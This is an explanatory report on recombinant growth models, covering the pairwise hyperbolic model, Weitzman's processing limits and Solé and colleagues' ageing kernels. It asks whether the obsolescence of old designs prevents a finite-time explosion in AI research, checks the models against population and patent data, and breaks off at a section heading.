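# Does the obsolescence of old designs prevent a finite-time explosion in AI research?

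## How can recombining old ideas produce infinite growth in finite time?

Recombinant growth is growth in which people make new ideas by combining existing ones. Researchers in economics, biology and physics have written equations for it, and in the simplest of these the number of ideas becomes infinite at a finite date. This is called a finite-time singularity, or a finite-time explosion. In some variants of the equations, the explosion no longer occurs when old ideas age out of use. The question here is whether anything similar holds for AI research, and it has become a practical question because AI systems increasingly help to do that research.

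AI researchers build new designs from old ones, where a design is any reusable product of research: an architecture, a training method, a piece of code, a dataset or a trained model. For example, when Google researchers introduced the transformer, the architecture behind most large language models, in 2017, they used an attention mechanism from 2014 (a way for a network to weigh which parts of its input matter), residual connections from 2015 (shortcuts past a layer) and layer normalisation from 2016 (which keeps the numbers inside the network in a steady range). They trained it with Adam, an optimisation method from 2014. If every design is a possible ingredient of later ones, each new design makes more new designs possible. But designs also drop out of use, as the recurrent networks behind machine translation largely did after 2017, and they then contribute nothing to new ones. Does this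 obsolescence prevent an explosion, or only delay it?

The economist W. Brian Arthur gave the best-known account of technology as combination in *The Nature of Technology* (2009). He argued that inventors build new technologies by combining existing ones, and that each new technology can then become a component of later ones. A jet engine, for example, combines compressors, turbines and combustion chambers, all of which engineers already knew how to build. Arthur described this process in words, and the mathematics below is a much simpler version of it.

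### The pairwise model

Suppose a field has N designs and any two of them can combine. N designs form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, which is close to N²/2 when N is large. Suppose also that a small, fixed share of the pairs yields a working new design each year. The rate at which designs appear, written dN/dt, is then proportional to N²:

dN/dt = μN²

The constant μ (mu) is the success rate of a pair multiplied by the factor of one half. In *Modelling Singularities in Macroevolution*, Bellina, De Marzo and Loreto (2025) derive the same equation for world population by keeping only the pairwise terms of a more general model of combination.

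The easiest way to solve it is to follow 1/N instead of N. As N grows, 1/N shrinks, and under this equation it shrinks at the constant rate μ. Anything that falls in a straight line reaches zero at a definite time, and when 1/N is zero, N is infinite. Starting from N₀ designs, the solution is

N(t) = 1/(μ(t_s − t)), with t_s = 1/(μN₀)

where t_s is the date of the explosion.

With 1,000 designs and μ at 0.0001 per year, for example, μN² comes to 100 new designs a year. The designs form 499,500 pairs, so about one pair in 5,000 produces a new design each year, and the stock grows at a modest 10% a year at first. But 1/N starts at 0.001 and falls by 0.0001 every year, so after ten years it reaches zero and N becomes infinite.

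The stock reaches 2,000 designs at year 5, 4,000 at year 7.5, 8,000 at year 8.75 and 16,000 at year 9.375. Each doubling takes half of the time left before year 10, and so half as long as the previous doubling. The doubling times never add up to more than ten years, so infinitely many doublings fit in before year 10. The stock reaches one million designs less than four days before then.

Two more familiar kinds of growth can begin from the same 1,000 designs at the same initial pace.

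| Year | Linear: 100 new designs a year | Exponential: 10% a year, compounded continuously | Hyperbolic: the pairwise model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 5 | 1,500 | 1,649 | 2,000 |
| 9 | 1,900 | 2,460 | 10,000 |
| 9.9 | 1,990 | 2,691 | 100,000 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 2,718 | infinite |
| 20 | 3,000 | 7,389 | no value |

In linear growth, dN/dt is constant, so the number of new designs per year doesn't depend on how many already exist. In exponential growth, dN/dt is proportional to N. Each design leads to the same number of new ones per year however many others exist, and the doubling time stays fixed, here at about seven years. In the pairwise model, each design leads to more new ones per year as the stock grows, because it has more partners. This turns exponential growth into hyperbolic growth, which follows a curve such as 1/(t_s − t).

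Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, treats all three as cases of one equation, in which the rate of growth is proportional to the current level raised to a power r. Growth is linear when r = 0, exponential when r = 1, and hyperbolic, with an explosion at a finite date, when r is above 1. If r is only slightly above 1, however, the explosion can be too distant to matter. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, gives a general formula for the date. With the same initial growth rate of 10%, the formula puts the explosion at year 10 for r = 2, year 20 for r = 1.5 and year 100 for r = 1.1.

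Growth can eventually outpace every ordinary exponential without reaching infinity in finite time. For example, Ord shows that if a quantity's rate of growth is proportional to its level times the logarithm of that level, the result is a double exponential, an exponential whose exponent itself grows exponentially.

The squared law can also arise without combining designs. In Kendiukhov's model, human engineers improve AI at an exponential rate until it matches them. AI then does the engineering, so its own level replaces the human level in the equation, and its rate of improvement becomes proportional to the square of its level. For illustration, Kendiukhov assumes that AI's level doubles every 18 months and starts at a hundredth of the human level. AI then catches up after about ten years, and its level becomes infinite roughly two years later.

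### How many ingredients, and how many still usable

A new design need not have exactly two ingredients. The transformer example above has four. The number of earlier designs that go into one new design is the combination order, k. If k is 1, each new design improves on a single earlier one and growth is exponential. If k is 2, the pairwise model applies. If k is 3, the rate rises with N³, which brings the explosion in the worked example forward from year 10 to year 5. Bellina and colleagues also solve a version that allows combinations of every size with equal odds. Its rate of growth is proportional to 2 raised to the power N, and it also explodes in finite time.

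The other assumption to relax is that old designs stay as useful as new ones. A researcher today is more likely to build on last year's training method than on one from 1995. An ageing kernel is a function that gives the likelihood that a design of a given age goes into a new combination. Weighting each design by this likelihood and adding up the weights gives the usable stock, S, which replaces N on the right-hand side of the equation. Suppose that of the 1,000 designs, 400 are as good as new, 200 have half their original chance of use, and the remaining 400 are no longer used. The usable stock is then 500. Since output depends on the square of the stock, the field produces 25 new designs a year instead of 100.

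A permanent cut of that size would only delay the explosion. Whether an explosion happens depends on how S changes as N grows, and some forms of ageing, such as those in a 2016 model by Ricard Solé and colleagues, can stop S from growing fast enough to produce one. The pairwise equation also leaves out the labour of invention. At a million designs, μN² amounts to 100 million new designs a year, and somebody has to make them work. In Martin Weitzman's 1998 model of recombinant growth, the need for this work limits growth.

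### The doomsday curve of 1960

Hyperbolic growth has already had one famous trial, on people. In November 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, published an article in *Science* entitled *Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026*. They had fitted a curve to 24 estimates of world population, running from the time of Christ to 1958, and obtained

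N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

with t in calendar years. The exponent is so close to 1 that this is almost exactly the pairwise solution, with people in place of designs. The reasoning was similar as well. People who can communicate join forces against hazards, so a larger population improves the odds of each of its members.

According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, population was doubling about every 30 years in 1960, and the curve implied that it would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen explains in Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the exact day was a joke, since 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fit had a margin of error of five and a half years either way.

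The date has now passed, and the population is somewhat above 8 billion. In Mapping Ignorance's *Friday 13 November 2026 will be doomsday* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern dates the point when population began to fall behind the forecasts to around 1993, more than thirty years after their publication. The gap then widened fast. The formula gives about 45 billion people for 15 November 2022, the day the United Nations marked the world population reaching 8 billion.

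According to Cohen, von Foerster made no allowance for people choosing to have fewer children. That change in behaviour ended the hyperbolic growth, not a shortage of land or food. Time magazine reported when von Foerster's article came out that he did not really believe in an infinite population and wanted societies to control their own growth. Rocha (2026), who discussed the article with him, recalls it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster’s “doomsday” equation* as a tongue-in-cheek argument for controlling growth before the planet's limits stopped it.

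The curve fit nineteen centuries of data, and its forecasts held for three more decades, but this success did not help identify the missing term. A similar curve could fit data on AI research just as well and still be missing a term.

### What an infinity in an equation means

Nobody expects the number of people or designs to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone who works on intelligence explosions takes the infinity literally, and says that they typically expect the model to stop matching reality at some point before the predicted date. A hyperbola can still be the best description of growth until then. Biologists likewise use an exponential curve to describe the early hours of bacterial growth in a dish, even though the bacteria stop following it when they run short of food.

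Researchers disagree about whether the predicted date of the infinity is informative. Kendiukhov argues that it can be, because an infinity is a convenient way to represent a change of regime and so helps to predict when the change will come. The worked example lends this some support, because the height of the true ceiling on designs hardly affects when growth reaches it. Growth would reach a ceiling of 100,000 designs at year 9.9, and a ceiling of a billion about five minutes before year 10.

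But that works only if growth stays on the curve until it is close to the ceiling. Bellina and colleagues object that the simple models leave out the limiting factors that cause a slowdown, so the date is practically useless for predicting when one will begin. They add that the estimated date shifts a good deal depending on the last observation in the data. Population growth supports their objection, since its rate peaked in the 1960s, some sixty years before the supposed singularity. A similar fit to output per head predicted that it would become infinite in 2005.

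Bellina and colleagues also make the more basic point that the number of designs diverges only if growth is continuous. The equation dN/dt = μN² assumes that designs are combined without pause and that each new design becomes an ingredient the instant it exists. If growth goes in steps instead, each step adds a finite number of designs to a finite stock, so the total is finite at every date.

The worked example can be rerun in yearly steps, so that designs from one year become available only in the next. The stock is then about 6,100 at year 10 instead of infinity, passes 16 million at year 15, and reaches a 107-digit number at year 20. This is not an explosion in the strict sense, because the stock stays finite, but the growth is still too fast to be reassuring. Ord points out that the squared law gives doubly exponential growth when taken in steps, and that no rule for the size of the steps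 can produce a true infinity while their duration stays fixed.

Bellina and colleagues advise caution about singularities because they regard real systems as discrete. Cortês, Kauffman, Liddle and colleagues (2022), in *The TAP equation*, study the same family of models and lean the other way. They accept that the stepwise version never strictly diverges, but they attribute this to dividing time into steps and still call the behaviour "blow-up". In research, the steps seem real enough, because somebody has to build and test a design before anyone else can use it. The continuous equation is a fair approximation only while that delay, which Ord calls the generation time, is short compared with the time the stock takes to double.

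In practice the two camps describe much the same thing. "Explosion" is best read as extreme acceleration that continues until the model breaks down, whether or not the equations contain an infinity. To prevent an explosion in this sense, obsolescence must do more than remove the infinity. It must also rule out extreme but finite growth, such as the number of designs doubling every few weeks.

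## What limits growth in Weitzman's own model?

The pairwise equation assumes that finding out which pairs work takes no effort. *Recombinant Growth* (Weitzman, 1998) also starts from ideas that combine, but it includes this effort and reaches a very different result. Weitzman compared research to an agricultural station where breeders cross plant varieties to get better ones. A station with 300 varieties has 44,850 possible crosses, far more than it can grow and assess. He concluded that growth is ultimately limited less by a shortage of new ideas than by "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form". Processing capacity is the effort available for this processing.

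### Pairs, and the money to test them

Let A be the number of useful ideas in an economy. They form A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs, which Tsur and Zemel (2006), in *Endogenous Recombinant Growth*, write as C₂(A) when they restate the model. Weitzman counts each pair once, in the period when it first becomes possible. The number of new pairs, H, is therefore the number of pairs now minus the number one period ago:

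H(t) = C₂(A(t)) − C₂(A(t − 1))

If the stock grows from 100 ideas to 110, for example, the number of pairs rises from 4,950 to 5,995, and researchers have 1,045 new pairs to examine. In the pairwise model, they could also return to the old 4,950 every year and keep finding new designs among them.

Growth can still accelerate when each pair counts only once. The essay *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* gives an example in which 1% of new pairs succeed. The first 100 ideas yield 49 more, and those 149 yield another 61. Growth looks roughly exponential for about five periods, but after that each period brings so many new ideas that all the earlier ones together are negligible. *On the Transition Dynamics in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (Privileggi, 2010) recounts Weitzman's proof that the growth rate can keep rising in this way. The pairwise model produces the same extreme but finite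 growth in yearly steps.

Weitzman then makes success depend on money. Suppose the economy produces output Y and spends a share s of it on research. Each new pair then receives sY/H, and it becomes a useful idea with probability π(sY/H). Here π (pi) is a function and has nothing to do with circles. It is zero when spending is zero, and it rises with spending, by less and less for each extra dollar, without ever exceeding 1. So

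new ideas in a period = H × π(sY/H)

Growth is limited because the number of possible pairs of ideas rises faster than the research budget. A stock of 100 ideas forms 4,950 pairs and a stock of 1,000 forms 499,500, so ten times the ideas make about a hundred times the pairs. If each stock grows by 10%, the smaller one gains 1,045 new pairs and the larger one 104,950. Even if the research budget also rises tenfold, from $10.45 million to $104.5 million, spending per new pair falls from $10,000 to just under $1,000.

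The limit on growth can change suddenly from a shortage of pairs to test to a shortage of money for testing them. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* continues its example by supposing that every test costs $1 million, so US GDP in 2020, $21 trillion, could pay for 21 million tests a year. In period 5, testing all 1.6 million possible pairs would cost less than a tenth of that GDP. One period later there are 153 million pairs, and testing them all would cost about seven times that GDP.

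### Why the cost of an idea stops falling

A larger stock of ideas makes research cheaper, up to a point. In Tsur and Zemel's continuous-time version, each new idea brings A − ½ new pairs, where A is the number of ideas in stock. One success among those pairs is enough to supply the next idea, which brings its own new pairs. About one pair in 100 has to succeed when there are 100 ideas in stock, but only about one in 1,000 when there are 1,000, so researchers can spend less on each pair.

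The cost of a new idea is the number of pairs tested multiplied by the spending on each. As the stock grows, the number of pairs rises and the spending on each falls, and the two changes eventually cancel out. When spending per pair is tiny, the cost depends only on how much the first dollar spent on a pair raises the chance of success, which is the slope of π at zero, written π′(0). If that first dollar gives a one-in-a-million chance of success, then a million dollars spread thinly over many pairs produces one idea on average. The cost of an idea therefore settles at 1/π′(0).

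Privileggi's *Takeoff vs. Stagnation in Endogenous Recombinant Growth Models* (2013) uses a success function that makes this easy to calculate: π(x) = βx/(βx + 1), where x is the spending on a pair and β = π′(0). For example, if β is one per million dollars, a pair that receives $1 million has an even chance of success.

| Ideas in stock | Possible pairs | Share of new pairs that must succeed | Spending per pair | Cost of one new idea |
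|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 10.5% | $117,647 | $1,117,647 |
| 100 | 4,950 | 1.0% | $10,152 | $1,010,152 |
| 1,000 | 499,500 | 0.10% | $1,002 | $1,001,002 |
| 10,000 | 49,995,000 | 0.010% | $100 | $1,000,100 |

With 100 ideas, the cost is within about 1% of its floor of $1 million. Even millions of additional pairs can together reduce it by at most about 1%.

Once the cost is constant, the number of new ideas per year is simply the research budget divided by that cost, or sY × π′(0). Output in this model comes from capital and from labour, and ideas make the labour more productive. If the economy also invests a fixed share of output in capital, then output, capital and ideas eventually all grow in proportion. New ideas per year are then proportional to the ideas that already exist, and growth is exponential. The long-run growth rate is

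g = F(s_K, sLπ′(0))

where F is the function that turns capital and labour into output, s_K is the share of output invested in capital, and L is the amount of labour, which Tsur and Zemel hold constant.

The number of ingredients per idea does not appear in this formula. In the pairwise model, combining three ingredients instead of two makes the explosion happen sooner. In Weitzman's model, it makes no difference in the long run, because there are already more untested combinations than researchers can test.

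The cost of testing, by contrast, has a large effect on growth. With a standard production function in which a third of income goes to the owners of capital, making testing ten times cheaper would raise growth from 2% a year to about 9%, if the investment shares stayed the same. Output would double every seven or eight years instead of every 35. But growth would then stay at 9%, and the cost would have to keep falling for growth to keep accelerating.

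The cost of processing therefore prevents a finite-time explosion in Weitzman's model. The model has no obsolescence, since every useful idea stays in the stock permanently and can be combined with any new one.

### How much rests on the first dollar

This result depends on π′(0) being finite, which Privileggi lists among the assumptions. Suppose instead that, at low levels of spending, the chance of success is proportional to the square root of the money spent on a pair, which makes π′(0) infinite. This example was worked out for this report and does not come from the papers. To get a success rate of one in A, researchers need to spend only an amount proportional to 1/A² on each pair. Each new idea takes about A pairs, so its cost is proportional to 1/A and falls towards zero as the stock grows. The number of new ideas per year is therefore proportional to output multiplied by A. Since output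 also rises with A, the growth of A is proportional to A raised to a power above 1, and the finite-time explosion returns.

A square root is a generous assumption, however, because it means that researchers who cut their spending on a pair to a hundredth always keep a tenth of their chance of success, no matter how little they were spending before. Most real tests have a minimum cost, and spending less than that yields no information. Weitzman's conclusion looks safe where there is such a minimum, but less safe in a field where researchers can screen candidates for almost nothing.

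Weitzman also looked at cases in which ideas become harder or easier to combine over time. According to *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, growth can halt if combining gets harder and ideas matter enough for progress, while a singularity is possible if combining gets easier. Recombination alone therefore does not rule out an explosion, although none occurs in the main model, where the difficulty of combining ideas stays the same.

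A rough calculation, again not from the papers, suggests that adding obsolescence to the main model would have little effect, because the economy already has more combinations of ideas than it can test. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 ideas are too old to be combined into new ones, although the economy still uses them in production. A new idea can then be combined with about 100 others instead of 1,000. With the success function in the table, the cost of a new idea rises by about 1%. Even if the usable stock stayed at 100 forever, each new idea would cost about $1.01 million and growth would still be exponential. Obsolescence can matter much here only if it leaves very few usable ideas, or if old ideas also stop contributing to output.

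### When research never gets going

Weitzman fixes the share of output that goes to research. Tsur and Zemel let a planner choose that share, along with saving, to give people the best stream of consumption over time. Growth still never becomes explosive. In the long run the planner settles on a constant research share, much as Weitzman assumed, but in their model the economy may also fail to grow at all.

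For growth to last, the long-run return on capital must exceed the rate at which people discount the future. Tsur and Zemel give the long-run growth rate as

g = (r − ρ)/σ

where r is that return, ρ (rho) is the discount rate and σ (sigma) measures how reluctant people are to let their consumption vary over time. The return depends on the cost of ideas. Research and capital compete for the same income, so on the best path a dollar must earn as much in one as in the other, and cheaper ideas raise the return on both. With r at 6%, ρ at 2% and σ at 2, for example, growth is 2% a year and the economy invests a third of its income. If capital again receives a third of income, a rise in the cost of an idea to a little over five times its old level would bring r down to 2%, and growth would stop.

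An economy that meets this condition can still stagnate if it starts with too little capital. For each initial stock of ideas, Tsur and Zemel find a minimum amount of capital, which in favourable cases is zero. Below the minimum, research is either never worth paying for or worth it only for a while, and the economy settles at a fixed level of capital and ideas. Outside money could raise such an economy above the minimum, but it could not restore growth in one that fails the condition on returns, which needs cheaper research or some other change in how it works.

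Privileggi estimates these thresholds numerically and finds that they fall as the initial stock of ideas rises. In the worked example, a new idea costs three times the floor when only two ideas are in stock, and about 12% more than the floor by the tenth idea or so. A shortage of combinations holds the economy back only at this early stage.

### Does processing capacity limit research today?

The economist Charles Jones agrees with Weitzman that the number of possible combinations of ideas is practically infinite, and that people are limited by their ability to process them. The scarce resource need not be money. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory* describes a 2018 model by Agrawal, McHale and Oettl in which researchers become less able to sort through combinations as their number grows, so progress slows but doesn't stop. The essay illustrates the problem with 266 ideas, which can be combined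 in about as many ways as there are atoms in the observable universe if combinations can be of any size.

It is harder to establish whether processing is what holds back research in practice. The most direct recent evidence comes from *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average, and about 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, reports that about 44% also said their main bottleneck had moved over the past two years to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection.

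This is roughly what we would expect from Weitzman's model when ideas become easier to generate but no easier to test. AI also creates some processing work. Among scientists who save time with it, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output, and 46% spend more than a quarter.

Scientists probably know whether they have more ideas waiting than they used to, so their answers are reasonable evidence of whether the backlog has grown. They are poor evidence of how much it has grown, because a scientist with three extra hypotheses and one with three hundred would both report an increase. The answers also can't establish that AI was the cause, since a cut in a laboratory's funding would lengthen the backlog too. Codreanu and colleagues recruited the scientists through online panels, which, as Hall points out, may have over-represented frequent users of AI.

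The quality of the waiting hypotheses matters even more. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study did not assess their quality, though he suspects many are worth considering. If they are good, more testing would produce more discoveries, and processing is the constraint. But if AI has mostly made it easy to write down mediocre hypotheses, the backlog can grow without research being any more constrained than before. To tell these cases apart, someone would have to give some laboratories more testing capacity and see whether they discovered more than the others.

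Records of how scientists use AI avoid some of the problems of self-report. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million scientific ChatGPT messages from 1,819 academics. The scientists followed up on about a third of their requests to have the output clarified, checked or revised. Within the same kind of task, they followed up more often when a request called for more expertise. So scientists still put work into the output, though chat logs don't record the hypotheses they write down but never test.

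The limit also differs greatly between fields. In *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, Zitnik (2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, costly and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate costs almost nothing. In those two fields, programs that generate many candidates and score each one have tightened the known bounds on some decades-old open problems. In Weitzman's terms, 1/π′(0) is very low in those fields and high in biomedicine, where laboratory automation has only begun to reduce it. James Zou, who has built virtual laboratories run by AI, told Hall that automation is so far mostly limited to some chemistry experiments, and that work with animals is much harder.

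Experiments in AI research are relatively cheap because they run on computers. But Codreanu told Gamble that computational fields are still limited by factors such as access to computing power, the cost of large simulations and the supply of good data and benchmarks. A researcher can test a small change to a training method in minutes, but may need a long and expensive training run to learn whether it still helps in a large model. AI systems can now do part of this testing. If they made it steadily cheaper as designs accumulated, the constant-cost assumption that leads to exponential growth in Weitzman's model would no longer hold.

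## How can ageing turn an explosion into steady growth?

Weitzman's model keeps every idea in the stock permanently. *On Singularities and Black Holes in Combination-Driven Models of Technological Innovation Networks* (Solé, Amor and Valverde, 2016) adds obsolescence to the pairwise model, where testing costs nothing. In this version of the model, the explosion can survive if old designs fade slowly, but if they fade fast enough, growth ends up linear, with the same number of new designs in every period.

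### Age counted in newer designs

Number the designs in order of appearance, from the first to the newest, which is number N. If τ (tau) is a design's place in this order, then N − τ is the number of designs that have appeared since, and this is what the model uses as its age. If Γ (gamma, in capitals) is the ageing kernel, which gives each design its weight, the usable stock is

S = ∫₀ᴺ Γ(N − τ) dτ

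Each of a new design's k ingredients comes from this stock, so

dN/dt = μSᵏ

If nothing ages, every weight is 1 and S equals N. With k = 2, this is the pairwise model again.

In displacement ageing, the kernel depends on how many newer designs exist rather than how many years have passed. Suppose a design loses half its weight once 1,000 newer ones exist. This takes a century in a field that produces 10 designs a year, but about five weeks in one that produces 10,000 a year. Displacement ageing therefore becomes faster in calendar time whenever research does. Ageing that depends on the calendar doesn't speed up with research and can have different results.

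Whether an explosion occurs depends on how the usable stock, S, grows with the total, N. With pairs, an explosion requires S to grow faster than the square root of N. If S grows exactly as the square root of N, then S² is proportional to N and growth is ordinary exponential. With k ingredients, S has to grow faster than the k-th root of N.

### Slow fading

Solé and colleagues first try a power-law kernel, in which a design's weight is its age raised to the power −γ. The exponent γ (gamma) sets the speed of ageing. At γ = 0.5, for example, a design with 100 successors has a tenth of the weight of a design with one, and a design with 10,000 successors has a hundredth. Old designs are rarely used as ingredients in new ones, but their weight never reaches zero.

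Adding up the weights gives S = N^(1−γ)/(1 − γ), so

dN/dt = μ/(1 − γ)ᵏ × N^((1−γ)k)

An explosion again requires an exponent above 1, so the condition is (1 − γ)k > 1, or

k > 1/(1 − γ)

An explosion is easier with more ingredients per design and harder with faster ageing. For each number of ingredients k, an explosion can occur only if the ageing parameter γ is below a certain limit.

| Ingredients per design (k) | An explosion requires γ below | Weight of a design with 1,000 successors at that limit |
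|---|---|---|
| 1 | no explosion at any γ | – |
| 2 | 0.5 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 1.0% |
| 5 | 0.8 | 0.4% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 0.2% |

Ageing steep enough to stop an explosion in a field that combines designs in pairs may therefore be too weak in a field that combines ten at a time, so the number of ingredients in a typical AI system matters.

Ageing below the limit still delays the explosion, and the delay can be very long. The example from the first section had 1,000 designs, k = 2 and μ = 0.0001 a year, and exploded in year 10. The dates below are not in the paper, but they follow from its equation.

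| γ | Usable stock at the start | New designs a year at the start | Exponent on N | Explosion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 2 | year 10 |
| 0.1 | 557 | 31 | 1.8 | year 40 |
| 0.25 | 237 | 5.6 | 1.5 | year 356 |
| 0.4 | 105 | 1.1 | 1.2 | about year 4,500 |
| 0.5 | 63 | 0.4 | 1 | never |

Much of this delay comes from the slower start. If μ were high enough for the field to begin with 100 new designs a year, the explosion at γ = 0.4 would come in year 50.

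When γ is exactly at the limit, N grows exponentially. Above the limit, N eventually grows as a fixed power of time. With pairs, that power is 5 at γ = 0.6 and 2 at γ = 0.75. In both cases the percentage growth rate falls steadily towards zero, although the number of new designs per year keeps rising.

The formula fails when γ is 1 or more. The newest designs have an age of almost zero, and zero raised to a negative power is infinite, so these designs alone would make the usable stock infinite. One fix, which is not in the paper, is to start counting age at one. At γ = 1, the usable stock is then the logarithm of N, which grows more slowly than any root of N, so no number of ingredients can produce an explosion. Above γ = 1, the usable stock never exceeds 1/(γ − 1), and growth becomes linear.

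This repair affects how to read the contrast Solé and colleagues draw between kernels with a long memory, which can allow an explosion, and kernels with a characteristic scale of ageing, which cannot. A power law with γ above 1 also rules out an explosion, even though it has a long memory in the sense that very old designs keep some weight. Whether an explosion is possible depends on whether the combined weight of all the old designs keeps growing, and how fast.

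### Fast fading

The second kernel is exponential. A design's weight is e^(−γ(N−τ)), which falls by the same proportion with every fixed number of newer designs. Here γ is a rate per design and is usually tiny. The usable stock becomes (1 − e^(−γN))/γ, and so

dN/dt = μ′(1 − e^(−γN))ᵏ, with μ′ = μ/γᵏ

While N is small, 1 − e^(−γN) is almost equal to γN. The equation then reduces to dN/dt = μNᵏ, and growth is hyperbolic if k is 2 or more, as it would be without ageing. When N is large, e^(−γN) is close to zero, so the bracket is close to 1. The rate of invention levels off at μ′, and growth becomes linear. This holds for every k, so adding ingredients cannot restore the explosion.

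Solé and colleagues illustrate this for pairs, with μ′ = 200,000, γ = 0.000002 and 5,000 initial designs. Without ageing, the explosion would come at t = 250. The table uses the paper's exact solution to compare the cases with and without ageing.

| Designs | Time reached without ageing | Time reached with ageing | New designs per unit of time, with ageing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
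| 10,000 | 125 | 127 | 78 |
| 50,000 | 225 | 231 | 1,800 |
| 100,000 | 237.5 | 245 | 6,600 |
| 500,000 | 247.5 | 260 | 80,000 |
| 2,000,000 | 249.4 | 270 | 193,000 |
| 10,000,000 | 249.9 | 310 | 200,000 |

The curves with and without ageing are hard to tell apart for most of the run. The model with ageing reaches 50,000 designs at t = 231, only six time units after the model without it. An observer who fitted a hyperbola to the data at that point would get a good fit and predict an explosion soon. At t = 250, when the number of designs becomes infinite in the model without ageing, the model with ageing has about 144,000 designs and its growth is still accelerating.

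The usable stock can never exceed 1/γ, or 500,000 designs, because each new design adds its own weight but also reduces the weight of all the older ones, and in the long run the two effects cancel. A stock of that size produces 200,000 new designs per unit of time, which is the final pace.

Exponential ageing always prevents an explosion in the strict sense, but if designs last long enough, growth can still accelerate enough to amount to one in practice. In the example, the growth rate rises from 0.4% per unit of time to a peak of about 16% at t = 262, and only then declines. The first doubling takes 127 units of time and the fastest takes just over four. If designs stayed useful for longer, with γ ten times smaller and μ the same, the peak growth rate would be ten times higher, at about 160%, and the final pace would be 20 million designs per unit of time.

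### The black hole

Solé and colleagues describe the obsolete designs as a "black hole" at the centre of the space of inventions. They count a design as obsolete, somewhat arbitrarily, once its chance of use has fallen to half its maximum. In their example, this happens when about 347,000 newer designs exist. The first design becomes obsolete at about t = 258, and the black hole keeps growing after that.

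Eventually designs become obsolete as fast as new ones appear, so the number that are not yet obsolete stays at 347,000. About 65% of all designs are obsolete when the total reaches one million, and 97% are when it reaches ten million. By then the field produces 200,000 designs per unit of time, so a new design becomes obsolete less than two units after it appears.

The image is a little too strong, because the equation still allows designs beyond the line to be used. A design just past it has almost half the weight of a new one. In the model, a forgotten design also can't regain its former weight, though this sometimes happens in real technology.

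### Adding designs with a single parent

Some inventions modify one earlier design instead of combining several. Solé and colleagues compare these to mutations, and give the example of a patent that applies an existing invention in a new field. Their mixed model adds inventions from mutations (k = 1) to those from combinations (k = 2), each with its own exponential ageing.

Mutations produce most new designs at first, and the stock grows roughly exponentially until about t = 50. By then there are enough designs for pairs to matter, and growth becomes faster than exponential. If designs age slowly as ingredients of combinations, the curve looks almost like an explosion over the period shown, but if they age faster, growth eventually becomes linear. In one of the cases, where γ for combinations is 0.00002, the equation implies a final pace of about 1,800 designs per unit of time, with about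 1,250 from pairs and the rest from mutations.

In the mixed model, a burst of faster-than-exponential growth can occur between a long exponential phase and a long linear one. The paper notes a resemblance to the history of patents, with mutations representing new kinds of technology and pairs representing patents that combine existing kinds. It calls this comparison a first approximation and does not test it.

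### Have patents grown this way?

In an earlier version of the paper, *On singularities in combination-driven models of technological innovation* (2014), Solé, Amor and Valverde did test the model by fitting a hyperbolic curve to the cumulative number of US patents, using data from 1980 to 2010. Of the explosion dates they tried, 2027 fitted best. The fitted growth was proportional to N raised to the power 2.14, close to the exponent of 2 in the pairwise model. The published version leaves out the fit and the date, and in it they write that they do not intend the model to reproduce the patent series.

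Leaving it out was sensible, because the result depended heavily on the choice of period. The preprint divides the whole record, which begins in 1835, into three phases. The exponent is about 1 during the Industrial Revolution and about 0.5 from then until the 1990s. For the most recent phase, the text gives about 2, but a graph caption gives 1.5. Only this last phase points to an explosion. Solé and colleagues warned in a footnote that choosing the period is "far from simple", since economic conditions and the patent office's policies affect the counts.

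The starting point of the count matters too. In the earlier paper *Topology and Evolution of Technology Innovation Networks*, Valverde, Solé and colleagues counted 2.8 million patents granted from the mid-1970s to 2005, leaving out the millions granted before then. They found that the number grew as time raised to the power 1.45, which does not reach infinity in finite time. So two of the same researchers found an explosion with one count and none with the other, although the two periods largely overlap.

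The fitted date is now very close, and the explosion has not begun. The curve implies that annual patent grants should have multiplied several dozen times between 2012 and 2025. In 2012, the United States issued 253,155 utility patents, the ordinary kind for inventions, according to the National Law Review's *Millions of U.S. Patents, Follow-Up Re: The Earliest Issued Patents*. For 2025, Crouch (2025), in *The Surprising Headline of 2025*, gives about 325,800, less than 30% more, and describes a plateau since 2021. IFI CLAIMS's *2025 U.S. Trends & Insights* gives 323,272, 9% below the 2019 peak.

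Worldwide growth is faster but also far from explosive. WIPO (2026), the United Nations agency for intellectual property, reports a record 3.9 million patent applications in 2025. This was 6% more than in 2024, the fastest growth in nearly a decade. China accounted for 1.9 million of them, according to Xinhua's *Global patent filings hit record high in 2025, China leads* (2026).

The longer American record shows no steady acceleration either. On a hyperbola, each doubling of the total takes less time than the one before. The patent numbers in FindLaw's *Issue Year and Patent Numbers Since 1836* allow a rough check. The total was about 640,000 at the start of 1900. It doubled by late 1918, again by mid-1951 and again by mid-1992, so the doublings took about 19, 33 and 41 years. The next doubling took about 27 years and ended in early 2019. The 2014 fit reflects this acceleration. At the 2025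 pace, the following doubling will take about 31 years.

Bellina and colleagues describe the growth of US patents since about 1860 as exponential. Doubling times range from 19 to 41 years, so this description fits the long trend fairly well but is a poor guide to any particular decade. The whole record shows no convincing sign that growth is heading to infinity in a finite time.

### Is ageing the reason?

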